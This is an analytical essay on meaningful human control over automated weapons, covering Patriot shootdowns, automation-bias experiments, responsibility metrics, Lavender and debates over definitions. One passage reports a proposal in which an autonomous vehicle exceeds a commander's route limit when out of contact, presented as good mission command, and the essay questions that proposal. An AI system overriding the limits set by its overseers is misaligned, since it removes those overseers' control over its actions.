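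The Patriot crew could have waited, and the Ministry of Defence thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. However, Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. Under the task group's six conditions, the crew could influence the weapon but did not understand the situation or the system well enough to know that they should wait.

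### An order with an unexpected result

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for an engagement. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As its missile approached the target's predicted position, it switched on its seeker, found an American F/A-18 fighter and destroyed it.

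The summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the system classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, whereas in Hawley's account the track did not correspond to any real object. Either way, the safeguard did not work as commanders intended. The missile could not launch until a person acted, but the person who acted did not realise that doing so would launch it. A human in the loop who misunderstands the system's mode may do no more than delay a launch.

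### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Patriot also did its intended job, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews would therefore have been right to trust the computer in all nine of these real attacks.

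But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would be right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, but there would still be about four false alarms beside nine real ones:

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

Nearly a third of the alarms would then be about friendly aircraft. The error rate is hypothetical, but the real result was not very different. Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements, two of which hit allied aircraft. A crew can have good reason to doubt each alarm even when the system identifies almost every flight correctly.

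The Defense Science Board concluded that operators needed more involvement and control. Hawley is less optimistic about what that can achieve. People are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and when something goes wrong they need time to regain their understanding of the situation before they can intervene. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system, and that an inadequately trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice.

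His evidence is mostly long experience with one weapon, so it doesn't yield a failure rate. But he had described these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted what happened. He wants to keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. Operators who trusted the machine too little would also be a danger during such an attack.

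People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Who takes the blame

An army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair. The evidence was much easier to interpret afterwards, and the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged them to do.

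Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a system that he or she could barely affect. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed it and decided how to use it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) connect this with designers' common habit of keeping a person in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even if that person may be unable to do so.

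The tactical director only partly fits the description. His order caused the launch, so he had a lot of influence over what happened, although he didn't understand it. The criticism that he should have aborted the missile fits better, because he would have had only moments to notice and correct a mistake that the arrangement had made easy to make.

Operators do not always get the blame. The British inquiry into the Tornado accident attributed it to the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training, IFF faults and airspace planning, among other things. The Ministry of Defence accepted that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. These causes explain the accident much better than "operator error" does, but, as with the tunnel robot, they may leave nobody in particular answerable for the deaths.

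### Air defence as a precedent

The Patriot is one of many automated air-defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises a study by Bode and Tom Watts, based on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and several well-known failures. They argue that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific uses of force. They cite an estimate by SIPRI researchers that 89 states operate air-defence systems, so the practice could affect many countries.

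A catalogue can show how the operator's job has changed, and failures can show how the new job goes wrong. Neither can show how often supervision works or fails, because cases in which an operator rightly stops a launch seldom become well known.

The study still challenges the argument that long-accepted weapons should pass any test of meaningful human control, because a weapon's age and the absence of objections to it do not show what its operators can do. Horowitz and Scharre used existing practice to work out what the test should contain. If that practice has itself been reducing control, a government could cite a crew with almost no influence as an example of an acceptable arrangement.

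### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Unlike accident reports, experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

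Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

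Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. In the statistical model, people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this.

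If that is right, a short introductory course could make operators more willing to accept a machine's advice but no better at judging it. But the experiment compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course, so the differences may come from whatever led some of them to learn about AI.

A person who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the machine well, so switching isn't the same as automation bias either. The participants also found the task hard, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser, so a high rate of switching in this group is weak evidence of how trained radar operators would behave.

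### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, three years after the original survey, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to future army officers at West Point, the United States Military Academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

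The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the civilians:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures in the second row are higher because they exclude rounds in which the advice was right. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and performance in practice. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

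The gap between the cadets and the civilians may even be an underestimate. There are only two possible answers, so wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change, but they switched to the wrong answer less often.

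The study's result on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, is less secure. Kahn and colleagues found it in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, and they conclude that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. However, the design would give 236 cadets about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count nearly all such rounds, including those in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds was not rejecting the advice.

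The comparison also can't establish that military training made the cadets more careful, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also more often men, knew more about AI, and answered in 2025, when AI tools were far more common than when the civilians answered in 2022. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

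### From a survey to a command post

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. A Patriot crew may watch a screen all night before an important alarm, and the experiment didn't test how boredom affects their judgement. It also measured only the mistake of following bad advice. Supervisors can also miss something because the machine gave no warning, but participants had no opportunity to make that mistake.

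Real software would probably also be right more often than the software in the experiment, where half of the eight kinds of advice were wrong. An army would be unlikely to buy a system that performed so badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software may therefore produce fewer errors overall but leave its users less likely to catch the ones that remain.

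It is harder to guess whether the other differences would raise or lower the 8.3 per cent figure. Fear of killing a friendly pilot might make an operator check more carefully, while fear of an incoming missile might make them check less carefully. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers would approve a wrong target in war, but it does show that wrong advice can lead people to change correct answers even when they can check the advice.

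### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose an information-theory measure of an operator's causal responsibility, meaning how much the person actually contributes to outcomes. They distinguish this from moral and legal responsibility.

They begin with how uncertain the outcome is, for instance whether the system will attack an object it has found. Then they ask how much uncertainty remains once someone knows the machine's recommendation. If the recommendation settles the matter, the operator has contributed nothing of their own. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the last word to a person, the formula is:

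Responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is the outcome, attack or no attack. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left about the outcome when *Y* is known.

Suppose the machine recommends an attack half the time, and the operator departs from its recommendation in 2 per cent of cases, whichever way it goes. The system then attacks half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

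*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.02 log<sub>2</sub> 0.02 − 0.98 log<sub>2</sub> 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 14 per cent. If the machine still recommends an attack half the time, the share changes with the rate of departure as follows.

| Operator departs from the machine in | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

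An operator who ignores the machine and decides by coin toss departs from its recommendation half the time and gets the highest possible score. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores zero, because the outcome can still be predicted perfectly from the recommendation. Neither score matches what most people mean by control.

The measure also doesn't show whether a reviewer has good reasons for overriding the machine. For example, two reviewers might each receive 1,000 recommendations, 500 to attack and 500 to hold fire, with the machine wrong ten times in each group. The first reviewer checks everything and corrects all 20 mistakes. The second checks nothing and reverses ten correct recommendations in each group by pressing the wrong button. Both have a share of 14 per cent, although the first has prevented all the errors and the second has doubled them.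 If the machine made no mistakes, the careful reviewer would always agree with it and score zero.

Douer and Meyer could reply that their measure describes what people add to the outcome on average, and a reviewer who never has anything to correct adds nothing. The measure is coherent and useful for comparing designs, but a person may be able to prevent an unwanted strike without having needed to do so yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition covers this ability because it depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Testers can check for the ability by planting errors, which would immediately distinguish the two reviewers.

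More worryingly, the model implies that the operator's share falls as the machine improves, even if a person stays in the loop. The model assumes a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is, and such an operator should defer more to a better machine even without automation bias. Douer and Meyer find that the share is often low even when people perform major functions, and they therefore consider broad policies of meaningful human control misleading. Their model leaves out time, so it treats a button that approves a strike and one that vetoes it as equivalent as long as the operator reaches the same decisions. The mortar example suggests that in practice the veto often gives the operator less control.

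### Lavender and the 20 seconds

People review recommendations one after another in real military operations as well as in these models. Kahn and colleagues report that Israel has used programs called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected fighters. These are decision-support systems, and people disagree about whether the requirement of meaningful human control covers them.

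In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack was lawful.

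Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

There appears to be no public record of review times that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be true of different units or different months. Twenty seconds might also be only the last step of a longer process, in which case we could learn little from the number. If the whole review took twenty seconds, the reviewer could hardly have checked the intelligence behind a name, and control would have been nominal.

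If reviewers are following commanders' rules when they accept the software's targets, the important decision is made by whoever chose the acceptable level of confidence, and the concern about control remains. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the individual. A reviewer who follows such a rule exactly may approve the same wrong targets as a careless one. Commanders would have to change the rule, because retraining reviewers would not help.

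Staffing also affects review. With the American Maven Smart System, about 20 people can do targeting work comparable to that of a cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war, according to figures that Kahn and colleagues quote. Some of the 2,000 presumably did clerical work that is no longer needed. But if the number of targets stays the same, far fewer people are in a position to notice a wrong one.

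### What training and design have changed

The army changed Patriot training after 2003, and trainees now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn to question the computer's classification of a track. The army also increased oversight of the decision to engage. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong.

Hawley doesn't give a measured effect for any of this. He observed that by 2017 courses were still not substantially longer, and operators still left the job before they had become truly proficient. In trials of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when crews met a situation they had not trained for. Hawley wants crews to practise difficult cases over a longer period instead of repeating drills, but the army had not adopted that approach.

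The aircraft experiments tested one change to what users see, which was how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested by its developers. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The label made almost no difference to the young civilians, who switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Since the experimenters assigned the labels at random, the label probably caused the cadets' change in behaviour. But the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate, so although the result shows that cadets pay attention to such a label, it doesn't show that the label helps them find the right answer.

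Explanations are a popular remedy but may backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Tornado shootdown shows why the check needs to be independent. The crew's only test was one the computer had already used, so an instruction to verify would not have helped them.

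The British inquiry led to several recommendations that did not depend on the supervisor's alertness: an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and closer coordination over the use of airspace. Any of these might have prevented the false alarm from reaching the Patriot crew. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations, but did not measure how many mistakes they would prevent.

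The most drastic remedy came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more allied aircraft during the war. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to obtain permission, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came, so the consequences of the delay remained unknown.

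## Disputes over the definition

Since 2013, people have argued about five questions concerning "meaningful human control": whose control counts and over what, whether control has a minimum or only degrees, whether a vague phrase is useful, which systems the phrase covers, and whether "control" is the right word. The US Air Force's requirement that it approve every Patriot launch illustrates the first question. The rule shifted some control over the weapon from the crews to senior officers, so whether it increased human control overall depends on whose control counts, and over what.

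### The pilot who never sees the target

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's position, the researcher Merel Ekelhof argues that control in ordinary air strikes is not something between a weapon and the person who fires it. The research behind the post included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Ekelhof's example is a routine F-16 mission against a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, and presses the release switch when a computer suggests it. The bombs then steer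 themselves by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission during the flight.

This is rather like Article 36's person at the fire button. One could argue that the pilot isn't making an informed decision, or that the pilot learned enough about a known target beforehand to make one. Ekelhof thinks this is probably the wrong question, because many people share the control and there is often no single decisive moment. Staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof suggests asking instead how the military organisation as a whole controls its most important targeting decisions, and warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting practice could weaken existing law.

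Article 36 could accept most of this. It wanted human control over individual attacks, and in the example people at a headquarters, rather than in the cockpit, chose the compound, estimated the harm around it and decided that a strike was acceptable. The example shows that control need not belong to the person who releases the weapon, but not that an attack can go ahead without anyone having judged it. With the radar-hunting munition, there may be nobody in the chain of command who chose the particular radar or looked at what was next to it.

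Shared control can also leave gaps. Suppose staff approve a compound as a target on Monday, a family takes shelter there on Wednesday, and the pilot bombs it on Thursday. Everyone did their job, but if nobody was assigned to check the compound again on Thursday, the organisation did not control the attack well.

### Processes and rules

Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 paper with Richard Moyes, later complained that people had misunderstood the idea. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written a week after a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff describes human control as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". Nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after its release. Roff thinks that insisting on a human trigger can do harm if it leads an army to use an unguided mortar instead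 of a more accurate weapon just because a person fires the mortar.

Much of this is in the 2016 paper. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* likewise calls the operator a "latecomer" to the interaction with the weapon, who arrives after the weapon's designers.

But Roff also gives an example that shows how much this view might permit. In it, a country's combat aircraft flies to certain coordinates, assesses threats with its own sensors, selects a munition, attacks and flies home. Roff says the aircraft could be completely permissible under meaningful human control, or might not.

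Every professional army has processes and rules, so if having them were enough, nearly every weapon would be under meaningful human control. Article 36 saw this problem in Lord Astor's 2013 promise. Roff answers that a weapon that doesn't comply with the rules is impermissible, so the degree of human control depends on what the rules contain. If they restrict the aircraft to one enemy airfield for ten minutes, a person can judge the attack in advance, but if they only require it to obey the law of war, no person has judged any particular attack. Roff also recalls that Moyes chose the individual attack as the unit because it would limit autonomous systems in time and space. An account based on processes still needs such a limit.

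### Degrees of control and a legal minimum

A legal rule on meaningful human control has to separate what is allowed from what is forbidden. Kwik notes in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that some lawyers would treat the absence of control as enough to make a weapon illegal in itself. Researchers who study people and machines, however, usually describe control as a matter of degree, because an operator can understand a system more or less well and have more or less time.

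*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to measure such control outside the armed forces. One method from automated driving scores how far each person involved with a vehicle can exert meaningful control. Surgical robots and self-driving cars also have scales of autonomy, from level 0 to level 5. Scores help engineers compare designs, but they don't show which designs are good enough.

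A single score can be misleading. For example, testers might mark two operators out of ten on each of the task group's six conditions. The first gets zero for the ability to influence the system and ten for everything else, while the second gets six for everything. The first operator's average is 8.3 and the second's is 6. A rule based on the average would favour the first arrangement, even though that operator can do nothing about what the system does.

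The obvious remedy, a minimum for each condition, may be too rigid because strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Kwik argues that a commander who doesn't fully understand a weapon can compensate by restricting it more tightly. This is plausible, since there is less to understand about a weapon that operates for two minutes in an empty field. Kwik also quotes two lawyers, van den Boogaard and Roorda, who say that the freedom to decide whether to use a weapon may fully compensate for not understanding its effects. That is much harder to accept, because a commander who has no idea what a munition will do can decide not to launch it, but has little control over it after launch.

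A sensible legal minimum for human control would vary with the weapon and its surroundings, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules. Under such rules, control can be a matter of degree and still have a legal minimum. That minimum must still be decided for each use, which is why the bracketed quantities in the task group's requirements are blank.

### Is vagueness useful?

Kwik considers an undefined phrase unworkable in international law. People often say, for example, that meaningful human control helps armies comply with humanitarian law, but nobody can test this claim until someone specifies what the control consists of. Article 36 had deliberately left the phrase undefined. In 2016 Moyes described it as "a space for discussion and negotiation", and according to Roff he privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate.

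The best argument for keeping "meaningful human control" vague is that the phrase got states to negotiate. The law of war already relies on imprecise words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sees benefits in imprecision when states regulate new technology by consensus, but wants a lower limit on what the phrase can mean. Crootof argues that nobody should interpret it in a way that conflicts with distinction, proportionality or feasible precautions, or give it a priority that undermines them. Under this limit, an army could not defend a less accurate weapon that kills more civilians by saying that a person controls it more closely.

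The comparison with "feasible" has limits. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a second reconnaissance flight was feasible before an attack, but both know that the duty is to verify the target. With "meaningful", they may disagree about what the duty is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a range of readings. Some people think a human must keep a hand directly on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some control by coding part of the targeting during development, even if the weapon later makes the individual decisions. The example of "feasible" shows that law can tolerate disagreement about borderline cases, but not that a treaty can work when its members have agreed to different rules.

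To address these disputes, Kwik collected statements about meaningful human control from 2013 to 2021 and looked for what they had in common. The resulting five elements follow the order in which a commander makes decisions. First the commander learns about the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact. Then the commander decides whether to use the weapon and, if so, how to restrict it. With this knowledge and these restrictions, the commander can predict what will probably happen. Accountability comes last because it depends on the other four elements. A commander who knew that a weapon was unsuited to a town and used it there anyway caused the harm, even if the machine selected the target.

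Kwik's framework is clearer than most earlier lists, and it answers part of the worry that nobody would be responsible. But the method worked less well for "linked control", Kwik's term for a live connection through which somebody supervises the weapon and can intervene. Sources that left out one of the other elements generally did not object to it, whereas some sources call linked control essential and others deny that the law requires it. Kwik kept it in the framework with a warning that opinions differ. The framework therefore does not settle whether a link is required, which is the most important question for a munition without one.

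Kwik also gave every statement equal weight, whether it came from a government or a single academic, so an element can be common in the literature even if no major military power accepts it. Kwik leaves for later work the question of how much reconnaissance or transparency the law requires.

Clearer wording may also show that the phrase adds little to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law of war already requires attackers to gather information about the target and its surroundings, so repeating this requirement under a new name creates no new duty. Roff and Moyes could reply that their requirement limits how much one "attack" may include, which existing law doesn't specify. That limit would be new, but governments satisfied with existing law have reason to resist it, and they don't have to state their objection as long as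 the phrase is vague.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. These munitions are a boundary case if a person has already picked the target. A weapon that only locks on to a target a person chose is not autonomous under the usual definition, but it is not always obvious whether the object it hits is still that target.

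If an operator marks a truck on a video screen when the drone is a kilometre away, and jamming then cuts the link, the drone's software determines what happens next. The drone flies at 25 metres per second, so it needs 40 seconds to cover the distance. In that time, a truck travelling at ten metres per second could move 400 metres.

| After the link fails, the drone | Who selected the object it hits? | Is it an autonomous weapon? |
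|---|---|---|
| Flies to the spot where the truck was | The operator, if the truck is still there | No |
| Follows the marked truck without losing sight of it | The operator | No |
| Loses the truck behind a building, then attacks the closest match it can find | Unclear | Arguably |
| Attacks any truck of the same type | The drone | Yes |

The third drone is the difficult one because the operator can't tell whether it has found the same truck again or a similar one that came out from behind the building, and the drone's designers may not be able to tell either. In the first case it has carried out the operator's decision, but in the second it has selected a target that no person ever looked at. The reports that Bode cites are about strikes without approval in the final stage, which could involve any of these versions.

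Classifying the drone doesn't determine how much control anyone has over it. The second drone isn't an autonomous weapon, but its last 40 seconds still need care because nobody can stop it if a bus pulls up beside the truck. Its operator did see the truck less than a minute earlier, while the commander of the radar-hunting munition may rely on photographs more than an hour old.

More autonomy might even improve human control under some definitions. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow that corrects its own course. No human controls it in flight, but it does what the archer intended. Devitt then suggests that if a child walked into a targeted building after launch, a projectile able to abort its mission by itself would prevent a harm. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, that projectile would be under better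 human control than one that carried on, because it responds to a fact that matters to the people who fired it. If control is defined as the power to intervene, the projectile's ability to abort would not improve human control.

### Software that only suggests

Decision-support systems are outside the usual definition because a person approves each target. The argument for including them is that this approval may mean very little. Bode warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", and that focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. If a reviewer has 20 seconds for each name, as +972 reported about Lavender, a treaty that covers only weapons leaves out one of the places where human control is weakest.

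The argument against including decision-support software in the treaty is that if influence on a commander's decisions were enough, it would be hard to know where to stop. Bode notes that armed forces use such software to organise information, make predictions and recommend actions. A program that combines sensor readings into one map affects what a commander decides, but so does all the other information the commander receives, including weather forecasts.

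One option is to include software only if it recommends a particular person or object for attack. Designers could get around this by having the software rank suspicious vehicles without displaying the word "attack". Another option is to regulate the approval instead of the software, by requiring that whoever approves a strike has enough time and information to reject it. This would also cover a target list that human analysts had compiled in a hurry. Armed forces that adopted the software to approve targets faster would probably oppose this requirement.

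### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose replacing the word "control". They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, and that it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a demand for control. They also repeat the familiar practical objections that constant supervision fails when links are jammed and slows the systems down.

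Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative on "mission command", which NATO and many Western armies have adopted. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. They want commanders to direct machines in a similar way. They use Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do.

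The paradox depends on defining meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. The task group, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Roff all allow for control without such a relationship, through decisions made beforehand. Restrictions do reduce the military benefit of autonomy, as the smaller search square showed, but this is not a contradiction, and armies accept similar trade-offs whenever they follow rules of engagement.

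*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) had earlier used the same term for something closer to prior control. Devitt is concerned that autonomous systems often act too fast or too slowly for people to follow, and suggests changing the speed in simulation. People would watch a cyber defence system in slow motion to work through each decision, and a long undersea patrol speeded up to stay alert. They would then write the advance control directive based on what they saw. Devitt expects this work on responsibility to contribute to an account of meaningful human control, but does not claim to settle what such control is.

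### The detour

Hepworth and colleagues provide a fictional test case, involving no weapon, that makes it easier to see whether "command" changes what people must do. An unmanned ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital during a battle. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

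A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and then takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the notice partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working as it should, since the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's larger purpose.

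That seems reasonable for an ambulance, but suppose the radar-hunting munition had the same freedom. It is near the edge of its five-kilometre square and its link has failed when a radar starts transmitting 350 metres outside, a distance equal to 7 per cent of the square's width. If the commander's purpose of destroying radars outweighs the limit, the munition may attack, even though the commander drew the boundary there because nobody had checked what lay beyond it. A commander can still recall a vehicle halfway through a detour, but approving a strike is no use once it is over.

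Hepworth and colleagues might reply that a commander can make some limits absolute, and they do say that machines should act within certified bounds. If those limits are absolute, their proposal requires much the same as the task group's prior control, so the new word changes little. If a machine may override limits when it is out of contact, the proposal lets it decide when an order no longer applies, which is a lower standard than prior control.

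The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues more clearly changes who must meet the requirement, moving accountability from the individual operator to the whole military unit, with its training, doctrine and chain of command. This suits Ekelhof's pilot well but is less convincing for machines, because mission command between people relies on subordinates who can refuse an unlawful order and can be tried for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the "equivalent of a rank", though they say they don't mean to treat robots as human. Roff and Moyes preferred to treat weapons as tools, so that responsibility stays with the people who use them.

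There is also little evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether four principles of mission command, including intent and initiative, could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", largely because of how their imaginary vehicle behaves. They acknowledge that measuring shared understanding between people and machines is still an open problem.

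Other proposed terms have similar difficulties. Bode prefers "agency", because people and machines influence each other throughout a decision. This term describes the situation well but gives no guidance on what to do. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* discusses "appropriate care", borrowed from medicine, and warns that states might interpret it too loosely. Roff thinks the American phrase about human judgement means essentially the same thing as "meaningful human control". Whichever term governments choose, they still have to decide how much control, agency, care or judgement a weapon needs.

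### Which disputes a definition could settle

One way to tell whether a dispute is about words or about weapons is to describe a case in full without using "control", "command" or "judgement", then ask both sides whether an army may do what the case describes. If they give the same answer, the dispute was about words.

Most people would allow the F-16 strike if someone had recently checked the compound. A definition could therefore settle much of the dispute with Ekelhof by requiring that someone in the chain of command, though not necessarily the pilot, judge the particular attack beforehand. The same people might well disagree with each other about Roff's aircraft, even after reading all its instructions.

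| Dispute | What a better definition could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what | Whether the person who fires must be the one who judges the attack | How large an area and how long a time one attack may cover |
| Threshold or degree | Which conditions need a minimum | How high each minimum should be |
| Vagueness | Which of two incompatible readings applies | Whether governments want it settled |
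| Which systems count | When a drone that finishes an attack has selected its own target | Whether to restrict software that suggests targets |
| Control or command | Whether a machine may ever exceed its limits | Whether that should be lawful for a weapon |

The dispute over the word "command" is probably the easiest to settle, because supporters of the word could say which limits are absolute. The dispute over vagueness is the hardest. Kwik or anyone else can write a precise definition, but a consensus body can adopt it only if every government accepts it, including those that agreed to the vague wording because it let them keep their weapons.
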